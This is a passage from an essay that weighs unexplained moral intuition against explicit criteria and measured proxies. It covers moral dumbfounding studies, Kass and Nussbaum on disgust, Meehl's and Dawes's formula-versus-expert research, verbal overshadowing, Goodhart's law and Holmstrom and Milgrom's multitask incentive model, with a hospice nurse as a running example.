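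They then interviewed 28 more students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. The interviewer reminded nearly all of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given, and 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was possible. Some had withdrawn the objection that the siblings *could* have been hurt. The interviewer's argument does not answer that objection, just as one drunk driver getting home safely does not give people a reason to stop condemning drunk driving.

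In a third study, Royzman and colleagues used a stricter test. To count as dumbfounded, a student had to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone, and condemn the act anyway. Four of 53 students met these conditions. In interviews, one of the four then changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been describing what most people think, so only one student still counted as dumbfounded.

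Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have since reported more dumbfounding than that. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they repeated the interviews and also ran the task online, where people could choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues then objected that agreeing with a reason does not show that one's judgement was based on it. They imagine a man who refuses to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, he says "Yeah exactly!", although the crowds had played no part in his decision. They therefore ruled people out as dumbfounded only if they had both agreed with a reason and written it down when asked to explain their verdict.

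| Study | Method | Dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| *Searching for moral dumbfounding* | Interviews | 17% |
| *Searching for moral dumbfounding* | Online, college sample | 20% |
| *Searching for moral dumbfounding* | Online, paid participants | 16% |
| Royzman and colleagues | Interviews | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Royzman and colleagues | Strict test, then interviews | 1 of 53 (2%) |
| McHugh and colleagues | Online, nobody excluded | 20 of 110 (18%) |
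| McHugh and colleagues | Online, leaving out people who agreed with a reason | 0 of 14 |
| McHugh and colleagues | Online, leaving out only those who had also written it down | 8 of 52 (15%) |

The objection has some force. Of the 22 people in the online study who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 12 had also agreed with a reason for condemning it, so agreeing with a reason is a poor guide to what moves people. But the revised test assumes that someone who did not write down a reason did not have one, and Ebels-Duggan rejects that assumption. A woman who has watched a secret break up a family may sense the danger to Julie and Mark without managing to write it down. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, that people may give fewer reasons when their minds are busy. One would expect this if they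 had reasons that took effort to retrieve, but inventing reasons takes effort too.

So perhaps one person in six will condemn such an act while admitting they have no reason, and it is unclear how many of them really have none. The studies also don't show whether these people are wrong. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, suggest that people learn taboos largely from how others react, because taboos are rarely discussed. Someone who learned that way would be as unable to explain a taboo that protects people as one that only hurts them.

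### Disgust as a guide

In 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass published *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an argument against cloning human beings. He granted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He argued that nobody should doubt that acts such as father-daughter incest or eating human flesh are wrong just because they cannot fully explain why. He also argued that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture.

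Martha Nussbaum replied to this line of thought in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). An angry person thinks somebody has done wrong, which other people can examine, whereas a disgusted person thinks of contamination, often even after proof that there is none. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that people were reluctant to drink juice after a researcher had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. Nussbaum argued that people extend this idea to groups they want to keep beneath them. Antisemites have described Jews as vermin, and high-caste Hindus have refused food that untouchables had handled. She concluded that onlookers' disgust at an act never by itself justifies making it a crime.

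Kass's examples do little to show that repugnance is wise. Most people can at least partly explain why incest between a father and daughter is wrong by pointing to his power over her, so the judgement does not depend on disgust. Nussbaum's history does not show that disgust is always mistaken, but if people feel it about as readily when nothing is wrong as when something is, it is very weak evidence. Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, years before the first child conceived that way was born, and millions of families have since found nothing repugnant in it.

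Kass's repugnance also differs from the appreciation that Ebels-Duggan describes, because her student has read the plays, while Kass was judging a way of having children before anyone could have met a child born that way.

### Telling insight from bias

Philosophers have proposed that a judgement is more trustworthy if it is stable, experienced people share it, it survives reflection, and nobody knows of a cause that distorts it. Two cases can test these marks. In the early 1980s some nurses were convinced that newborns felt pain, although they had no way to measure it. In 1958, when Gallup asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, only 4% approved, and many of the rest would have said that it was simply wrong. A useful mark should have given people at the time more reason to trust the nurses' conviction than the disapproval of these marriages.

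The stability of an unexplained judgement does not show that it is evidence of value. Checking whether a feeling is still there a week later will catch a judgement that came from tiredness or a bad mood, but a lifelong prejudice passes this test easily. Opposition to interracial marriage, for example, lasted for generations.

Agreement alone is no better as evidence, since 4% approval of interracial marriage is close to unanimous disapproval. Growing up together tends to make people agree. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did, so a panel drawn from any one of these groups could mistake its own consensus for evidence that it was right. Agreement among people with relevant experience is more promising. The people who knew most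 about interracial marriage were the couples themselves, and few of them would have been disgusted by it.

But the experience has to be of the right kind. Surgeons also worked with newborns, and many doubted that the babies felt pain. The surgeons saw them paralysed for surgery, while nurses saw them crying and grimacing on the ward. Experience can also corrupt judgement. Lowney remarks that we want a doctor who has suffered, but not a judge who has taken part in evil.

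Reflection can change moral judgements, though not always for the better. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. In 1958 that might have made moral judgements worse, because segregation was a norm. Reflection is a better test when it includes an uncomfortable question. A white man who opposed interracial marriage could have asked himself whether he would accept a ban on his own marriage because his neighbours found it disgusting.

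The two cases differ most in whether the feeling has a distorting cause. Every feeling has some cause, so to discredit a feeling, a critic has to show that its cause would have produced it whether or not anything was wrong. Segregation taught white children to recoil from black people regardless of how any marriage turned out. The nurses' conviction came from cries and grimaces, which are more likely when a baby is in pain.

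Incest falls in between. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that children who grow up together become averse to sex with one another. If he was right, the aversion usually guards against inbreeding, but people would feel it even when contraception had removed that risk. This weakens the feeling as evidence about Julie and Mark in particular, but does not affect the other worries about families.

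This last mark is open to abuse, because a hostile critic can think up a distorting cause for almost any judgement, so the cause has to be one that somebody can check. If the frightened man reminds the nurse of her father, she can ask a colleague who never met her father to sit with the man for ten minutes and give a separate judgement.

### Reasons for oneself and reasons for others

A woman may marry a man because of a love she cannot explain, but she may not make her sister marry his brother on the same basis. Philosophers discuss this difference in debates about public justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that on fundamental political questions citizens should rely on reasons that other reasonable citizens can accept. Ebels-Duggan points out that people must at least be able to report such reasons to each other, and she counts this view among those that wrongly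 tie having a justification to being able to state it.

A follower of Rawls can accept everything she argues about love and Shakespeare. The requirement can express respect for the second person, who has to live under the law, without expressing any doubt about whether the first has a good reason. If nobody can explain to that second person what the law is based on, they cannot distinguish insight from prejudice or argue back.

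A Scottish parliamentary committee showed little of this respect in January 2016. As McHugh and colleagues recount, it took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, on the grounds that there was no public interest in taking it further. The petition had claimed that the law was discriminatory and breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The committee did not discuss these claims, and its chair reportedly called the idea "abhorrent". There are respectable arguments for the ban, such as the difficulty of knowing whether consent within a family is free, and the committee owed them to the people the state may punish.

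A strict requirement that governments give public reasons for their policies would rule out too much. Governments tax people to protect the Grand Canyon, though nobody can fully explain why it is worth protecting. But a reason can be public without being complete. An official can describe the place, report what it has meant to many kinds of visitors, and invite a doubter to go and look. The doubter may remain unmoved, but she can test the claim for herself.

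Another danger is that articulate people will always win. Newborns could not argue for painkillers, and the nurses who believed they felt pain had less to cite than doctors who could quote neurology. An unexplained conviction should therefore be enough to start an inquiry, even when it is not enough to justify a rule. How much more support it needs depends on what its holder asks other people to give up. The nurse can spend her own lunch break with the frightened man because of a feeling. But if she wants time that would have gone to the other three patients, their families can fairly ask for something they could check, such as how he was when she left him yesterday.

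## When do explicit criteria beat unexplained judgement?

If the families want something they can check, the hospice could divide the nurse's time by formula instead of relying on her feeling. It might give each patient points for recent pain scores, signs of agitation and having no relatives nearby, and send her first to whoever had the most points. Since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly compared crude formulas like this with trained professionals, and the formulas have usually predicted outcomes at least as well.

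### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two methods of prediction. In an example from Aegisdottir (2006), a psychologist who says she has the impression that a client may be suicidal is using the clinical method. With the statistical method, she would enter facts about the client into an equation or a table, which would give the same answer whoever used it. Meehl reviewed studies that had tried both methods and found that the statistical one predicted better. By 1965 he knew of only one study that favoured the clinicians, and a colleague disputed even that one.

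The evidence later grew to 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, summarised in Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. About half of the studies showed little difference. The average advantage is modest, but a formula costs almost nothing to apply, which favours using one even when it is only as accurate as a clinician.

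The formula does not have to be very good, as Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* with data from his own psychology department in Oregon. To predict how highly the teaching staff would rate graduate students some years after admission, he put each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them up. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, although that figure comes from just 23 of the 111 students.

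Dawes also collected results from other studies. For each study, he and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, except that each factor had to count in the right direction. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual result.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
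| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The judges who predicted grades were graduate students, not experts. But the clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis also did worse than equal weights, and only 5 of the 29 did better individually.

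### Why consistency helps

Unlike a person, a formula applies the same weights every time. A clinician may take a patient's sleeplessness seriously on Monday and hardly notice it on Friday, because she is tired or because her previous patient slept even worse. To make the imitating formulas in the table, researchers worked out how much weight each judge had typically given to each factor, then applied those same weights to every case. The formulas beat the judges they imitated in all five studies.

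Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, so the judges apparently had no special insight beyond knowing which factors were good signs and which were bad.

The exact weights matter little because different weightings tend to put people in much the same order. Take two uncorrelated factors, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One formula, 2X + Y, gives X twice the weight of Y, and another, X + 2Y, does the reverse. The covariance of the two totals is 2 + 2 = 4, and each total has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. When the factors tend to rise and fall together, as exam scores and grades often do, the correlation between the totals is even higher.

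Experts are still needed to decide what goes into the formula. People are good at gathering information but less good at combining it, according to earlier reviews summarised by Kuncel (2013). Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors recorded features of each sample and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the recorded features did predict survival. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes replace their own judgement with a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate, though they accept that finding the formula takes expertise.

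These comparisons usually gave both sides the same recorded information, which may be unfair to the nurse, who may have noticed something that is not on the chart. Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and Dawes points out that an exception made for one person can harm another. A department that admits a student with low scores because of her special talent turns away someone with higher scores, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The three patients who lose the nurse's time are in the same position.

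### What a formula takes for granted

Every study in this tradition tests which method better predicts an outcome that somebody has already chosen and recorded, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a date of death. The results therefore cannot show whether that outcome was the right one to care about.

In one of Dawes's own examples, unexplained judgements are the standard a formula has to meet, so the formula can't beat them. A doctor asked him in a bar whether a formula could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. Dawes proposed subtracting how often a couple fought from how often they made love. A colleague had records from 42 couples. All 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. The researchers knew which couples were happy only because one partner in each had told them. If a woman who fought constantly with her husband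 said that she was happily married, her answer would count against the formula, not against her judgement.

Counting may also have influenced how the couples rated their happiness. In a later study in Texas, the correlation between the formula and happiness was 0.81, about twice the 0.40 that Dawes had found in Oregon, perhaps because the Texan couples rated their happiness after weeks of keeping score. One participant decided to get a divorce after noticing that she was fighting more than loving, though she may have learned something true about her marriage. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises readers to ask about the relationship before they start counting.

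Dawes called his outcomes "short-term and unprofound." A university would rather admit people who will have fulfilling careers, but even with an agreed definition, nobody could record that for at least 20 years. He suggested adding up a few things that probably contribute, such as intelligence and past achievement. He also argued that sceptics had no reason to think experts would do better with distant outcomes, since these are harder for everyone to predict. That is a fair reply to someone who trusts the admissions committee, but it does not make the formula reliable. Without records of who had a fulfilling career, nobody can find out that a factor counted in an applicant's favour is actually associated with less fulfilling careers.

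Explicit criteria can improve a decision about values by separating it from questions of fact. In 1974 the Denver police wanted bullets more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that these would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and asked the experts only to score each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause serious injury or harm bystanders, and the city council accepted it.

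The method worked well because it led to a bullet that both sides could prefer to the old one. If every bullet that stopped attackers better had also killed more people, giving the two considerations equal weight would have been a controversial moral choice that no ballistics test could have supported.

### How explaining can spoil a choice

Psychologists have also studied how looking for the reasons behind a preference affects it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.11 for those who had explained their preferences and 0.55 for those who had written about their degree.

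Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down what is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then rate the jam to match. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out weaknesses in the experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so their reasons may have been based on blurred memories. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after each taste and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to settle anything. It is also unclear why students should like the same jams as experts.

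In their second experiment, 243 students chose between university courses. Some had to give reasons, and others had to assess every feature of every course, as if filling in a form. Both groups' choices departed further from expert opinion, measured by the ratings of students who had taken the courses, than the choices of students who did neither. Assessing every feature seemed to make the courses look more alike.

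In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided the problem with experts by letting people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 women five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Each woman then privately chose one to take home. Twenty of the 21 women who had given no reasons chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons.

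About 25 days later, a caller asked the women, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, the women who had given no reasons scored 0.26 and those who had given reasons scored −0.26. Wilson and colleagues think that the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. The women wrote about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but the two numbers were closer for the paintings. The women's old tastes returned once they stopped thinking about their reasons.

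This explains the choices well but the later disappointment less well. Women who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than those who chose one without giving reasons (−0.10 against 0.23), although by this account they had picked what they really liked. The groups are small, and neither the jam nor the poster experiment seems to have had a large, pre-registered replication. Wilson and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker for people who know the subject, and absent for something like a can opener, where the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. They also note that examining one's reasons might do some good if the feeling is a racial prejudice.

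Experiments have not consistently shown that people choose better without deliberating. In a well-known Dutch experiment, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, against 25% of those who deliberated instead. But the MIT Press Reader reports that a later test with nearly 400 people found no such advantage, with about 60% choosing the best option whether they had deliberated or been distracted.

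### Describing a face

The best-tested example of people doing worse after putting something into words concerns memory. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber in writing were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had listed American states and their capitals. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

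Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin (2014), in *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report*, describe how 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with Schooler's original video and line-up. Participants watched the 44-second film, spent five minutes either describing the robber or naming countries and capitals, and did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing eight faces. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. But one laboratory noticed that the shared instructions put the description before the crossword, while the original experiment put it after the delay. When 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the original order, the drop was 16 points.

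The effect is therefore real, smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing. It may not show that describing a face damages the memory of it, because the robber was in every line-up, and a witness who had only become more cautious and answered "not present" would also have counted as wrong. An identification is also easier to check than a preference, because there is a fact about who robbed the bank. The finding makes it more plausible that describing something can interfere with a judgement that does not depend on words, but it is not direct evidence about judgements of value.

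### Choosing what is easy to defend

People may also choose badly because they want a choice they can justify. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, tested this in *Value Seeking and Prediction-Decision Inconsistency* (1999) by offering people a choice between a half-ounce chocolate heart worth 50 cents and a two-ounce chocolate cockroach worth two dollars. About two-thirds chose the cockroach, but fewer than half expected to enjoy it more.

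Two dollars is plainly more than 50 cents, but "I'd rather not eat a cockroach" sounds like a childish reason to turn down four times as much chocolate. Hsee argued that people want their choice to seem rational, so they favour features that are easy to compare over the experience they expect to have. Nobody in this experiment had to defend their choice to anyone else, so the pressure to justify it is Hsee's explanation of the result, not something he observed. Some people may also have planned to break up the big chocolate and share it. Still, if people only wanted enjoyment, it is hard to explain why their choices differed from what they expected to enjoy.

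A daughter choosing a hospice for her father could make the same mistake. One hospice reports that 92% of its patients had visits in their last days and another reports 88%, but she felt that the staff at the second were kinder. If she expects her brother to question her decision, she may choose the first because the four-point difference is much easier to explain to him than her impression of the staff.

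### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions work, such as experienced fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when an unexplained judgement deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking individual shares does not. They added that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

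In one of their examples, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They could learn to judge this well because infection changes how a baby looks and the test soon showed whether they were right. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers then interviewed them in detail about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The interviews turned an unexplained judgement into criteria that other nurses could learn.

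Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true. Dawes gives a milder example of a waiter who neglects the customers he expects to tip badly, and so gets bad tips from them.

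The hospice nurse's conviction that she should spend both hours with the frightened man combines judgements that meet these conditions to very different degrees. She thinks he will be calmer if she stays. Her intuition about this is probably good, because she has sat with many frightened people and seen within minutes whether it helped. She also thinks the other three will manage without her, but experience has taught her much less about this, because when she stays with one patient she does not see what happens to the rest. To supply some of the missing feedback, she could write down what she expects for each patient before her shift, as Dawes advised clinicians to do with their predictions, and the hospice could have a colleague look in on the other three and record how they were.

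Her remaining judgement is that his need matters more than theirs. No test can confirm that, so she gets no feedback on it, even if her colleague carefully records how the patients were. After 20 years of making such decisions, she may be much surer of this judgement without ever having had a chance to correct it.

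## What happens when people are judged by measured proxies?

Nobody can check the nurse's judgement about whose need matters most, so the hospice may prefer to judge her by something it can count, such as visits. In a 1971 speech to a marketing conference, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described how a sensible preference for counting can go wrong in four steps. He called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense during much of the Vietnam War.

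### From counting to denying

Yankelovich's steps were roughly these:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure.
2. Disregard whatever is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Assume that whatever is hard to measure is not very important.
4. Say that it does not exist.

It is fine to measure what is easy to measure. Disregarding the rest is a decision rather than an inference, so it may be unwise but isn't a logical error. It can be reasonable when the choice at hand doesn't affect what is left out. A hospice choosing between two brands of bed can ignore how kind its nurses are, because the bed makes no difference to that. But it is unreasonable to ignore a frightened patient's comfort when choosing between staffing plans, because the plans may affect it a great deal.

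The last two steps are logical errors, because something can be real and important before anyone can measure it, as newborns' pain was. Failing to find something is evidence against its existence only if the search would probably have found it.

In one story, General Edward Lansdale told McNamara in 1962 that his list of ways to track the war needed an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara reportedly wrote it down in pencil, then erased it because it was not measurable. He relied instead on figures such as the number of enemy dead. The war went badly for many reasons, and the counts of enemy dead were themselves unreliable, so Yankelovich oversimplified when he blamed America's defeat on this approach. McNamara may also have given up on measurement too soon, since interviewers could have asked villagers what they thought, and even rough answers would have been more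 useful than none.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a figure just because it is a number. If a hospice's visits fall by half, a manager who replies that care cannot be counted is ignoring good evidence that something has changed.

### Goodhart's law

The McNamara fallacy is a mistake by the person reading the figures, but figures can also become misleading because the people they describe respond to them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control what happens. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

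Suppose that before anyone counted visits, the hospices that made the most visits also gave the most comfort, because conscientious managers arranged both. An inspector could then have used visits to guess which hospices were good. Once she publishes the counts, any manager can raise a hospice's count by sending nurses on five-minute visits, and a high count no longer indicates a conscientious manager. The formulas that outperformed experts at predicting outcomes mostly avoided this problem, because few of the people they described were trying to change their scores.

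Strathern's wording is too strong. If a swimming club gives a badge to every child who swims a length, it will get children who can swim a length, because there is hardly any other way to earn the badge. A target stops being a good measure when people can reach it more easily without producing the good it stands for.

How the figures are used also matters. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its cars, and contrasts this with managers' use of figures to reward and punish. Officers have little reason to distort reports that only help them do their job, but they have a reason to record a burglary as lost property if their promotion depends on low crime figures.

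### A teacher with ten hours

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why so many employers pay a fixed wage, even if paying for results would make people work harder. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one task affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. The paper's opening example was the American dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests.

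A simple version of the model shows how this could happen. A teacher has 10 hours a week to divide between drilling for tests and encouraging curiosity, and an hour of either takes her the same effort. The value to her pupils is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, √(drill × curiosity), so they need some of both. She is paid a fixed wage and does not mind how she divides the time, so she follows the head teacher's advice to split it evenly. Her pupils then get a value of √(5 × 5) = 5, the highest possible.

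The school then offers her £2 for each hour of drill. It can work out those hours from the test results, but it cannot measure curiosity.

| Hours of drill | Hours on curiosity | Value to pupils | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | £10 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 | £14 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 | £18 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | £20 |

Each hour she moves to drill earns her £2 and takes no extra effort, so she moves all ten, and the value to her pupils falls to zero. A bonus of one penny would have the same effect. If the money persuaded her to work 12 hours, she would spend all 12 on drill and the value would still be zero, although the test results would be higher than before.

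Holmstrom and Milgrom's general version has the same structure. An employee puts effort t₁ into an unmeasurable task and t₂ into a measurable one, and how much she likes or dislikes the work depends only on her total effort, t₁ + t₂. She enjoys working up to a certain point, so she will put in that much effort without a bonus. The employer receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and pays a wage of αx + β, where x is a possibly inaccurate measure of t₂, α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed pay. The unmeasurable task is essential, so B(0, t₂) = 0.

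If α is zero, the employee divides her effort as the employer asks. If α is positive, she puts all of it into the measured task and produces nothing of value. If α is negative, so that good results reduce her pay, she abandons the measured task, which also leaves the employer worse off. The employer therefore does best by paying no bonus, even if the employee does not mind uncertain pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and dates are easy to check. A builder in a hurry may be less careful about details and less willing to give advice. Commercial contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check the quality too.

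### When a bonus does less harm, or none

The fall to zero depends on the assumptions. If the value to pupils were the average of the two kinds of hours instead of the square root of their product, ten hours of drill would be worth 5, the same as an even split, and a bonus that drew out extra hours would help. The teacher must also be willing to work ten hours without a bonus. If she would stay at home without one, a fixed wage would produce nothing either.

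The two tasks also have to compete for her effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when they may not. If the school can measure drill perfectly and the teacher does at least some of both tasks, it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more drill, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on curiosity. The fraction is how much work on curiosity the teacher gives up for each extra unit of drill, which depends on how burdensome she finds different mixes of the two. Suppose an extra hour of drill is worth £3 and an extra hour on curiosity is worth £2. If each hour of drill displaces half an hour on curiosity, the best bonus is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = £2. If it displaces two hours, the best bonus is −£1, so the school should discourage drill. But the tasks may help each other, for example because children who read fluently are easier to interest in books.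 If each hour of drill leads the teacher to spend half an hour more on curiosity, the best bonus rises to £4.

The most doubtful assumption is that the teacher does not mind how she divides her time. A small bonus reduces the value to zero only if this is true, and most teachers presumably care at least a little about what their pupils get out of school. If one more unit of value to her pupils matters to her as much as the bonus for one hour of drill, she will choose about 8.5 hours of drill, and the value will fall to 3.5. If it matters ten times as much, she will move only half an hour to drill, and the value will remain almost 5.

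Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for results, while a colleague on a fixed wage ran the discussions. Rules can sometimes replace incentives, so the head could put a weekly discussion on the timetable. If the school could measure work on curiosity as accurately as drill and paid the same for each, the teacher would have no reason to favour drill, and the bonus could bring extra hours of both. The model therefore supports weaker rewards where something important goes unmeasured, but it also supports trying to measure it.

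### Experiments in schools and factories

In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested prizes for teachers in Kenya. They randomly chose half of 100 primary schools and offered their teachers prizes based on pupils' exam results, with a penalty for teachers whose pupils missed the exams. More pupils took the exams, and scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but neither rose nor fell on others. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. The prizes seem to have improved exam results without much more learning.

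Fuhai Hong and colleagues offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for the quantity they produced and also tracked quality, which the bonus did not reward. Across 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations, the bonus raised quantity but lowered quality (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2013).

*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared a metric with managers' judgement, which neither of the earlier experiments did. It covered 234 schools in a private chain in Pakistan. In 2018, one group of schools promised every teacher a 5% raise. The others ranked their own teachers and gave them raises of between 0 and 10%, with the same proportion of teachers at each level. Some of these schools ranked teachers by how well their pupils did in tests compared with other pupils who had started at the same level. In the rest, managers used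 their own judgement to rank teachers, but had to announce criteria in advance, such as managing behaviour or improving pupils' spoken English.

Both kinds of ranking raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with flat raises, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Pupils also did better on questions from international tests and the previous year's syllabus, which their teachers would not have prepared them for, so they had probably learned something.

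The researchers also surveyed pupils' socio-emotional development, including whether they loved learning and whether they wanted to change schools. On a combined index, pupils scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher in schools that based teachers' raises on managers' judgments than in schools that based them on test results. This gap was significant only at the 10% level, and neither group differed significantly from the schools with flat raises. The clearest difference was that more pupils wanted to leave the schools that based raises on test results. Love of learning also seemed to be lower there. But inquisitiveness, the survey's closest measure of the curiosity that the teacher with ten hours neglects, did not differ significantly. These figures do not firmly support Andrabi and Brown's conclusion that pay based on test results harmed pupils' socio-emotional development.

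Their evidence about teaching is more detailed, because they recorded 6,800 hours of lessons. Where pay depended on test results, teachers spent 0.76 minutes of every 20 on test preparation, compared with 0.14 minutes in schools with flat raises. That is a fivefold increase, but over ten hours of lessons it means about 23 minutes instead of four. These teachers also shouted at pupils more and scored 0.07 points lower overall for teaching quality on a seven-point scale. Teachers whose managers judged them showed no such decline, and they came to work six more days a year.

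The managers were well placed to judge, because they observed each teacher nearly five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do. In the fifth of schools where teachers thought their managers were the poorest judges of effort, ranking by judgement had no detectable effect on test scores. Managers also took test results into account. When they rated imaginary teachers, they gave pupils' progress in tests about twice as much weight as attendance or classroom discipline. The experiment therefore compared using test results alone with using them alongside classroom observation, so it supports combining the two more than abolishing tests. Brown (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in March 2025, so the results may change.

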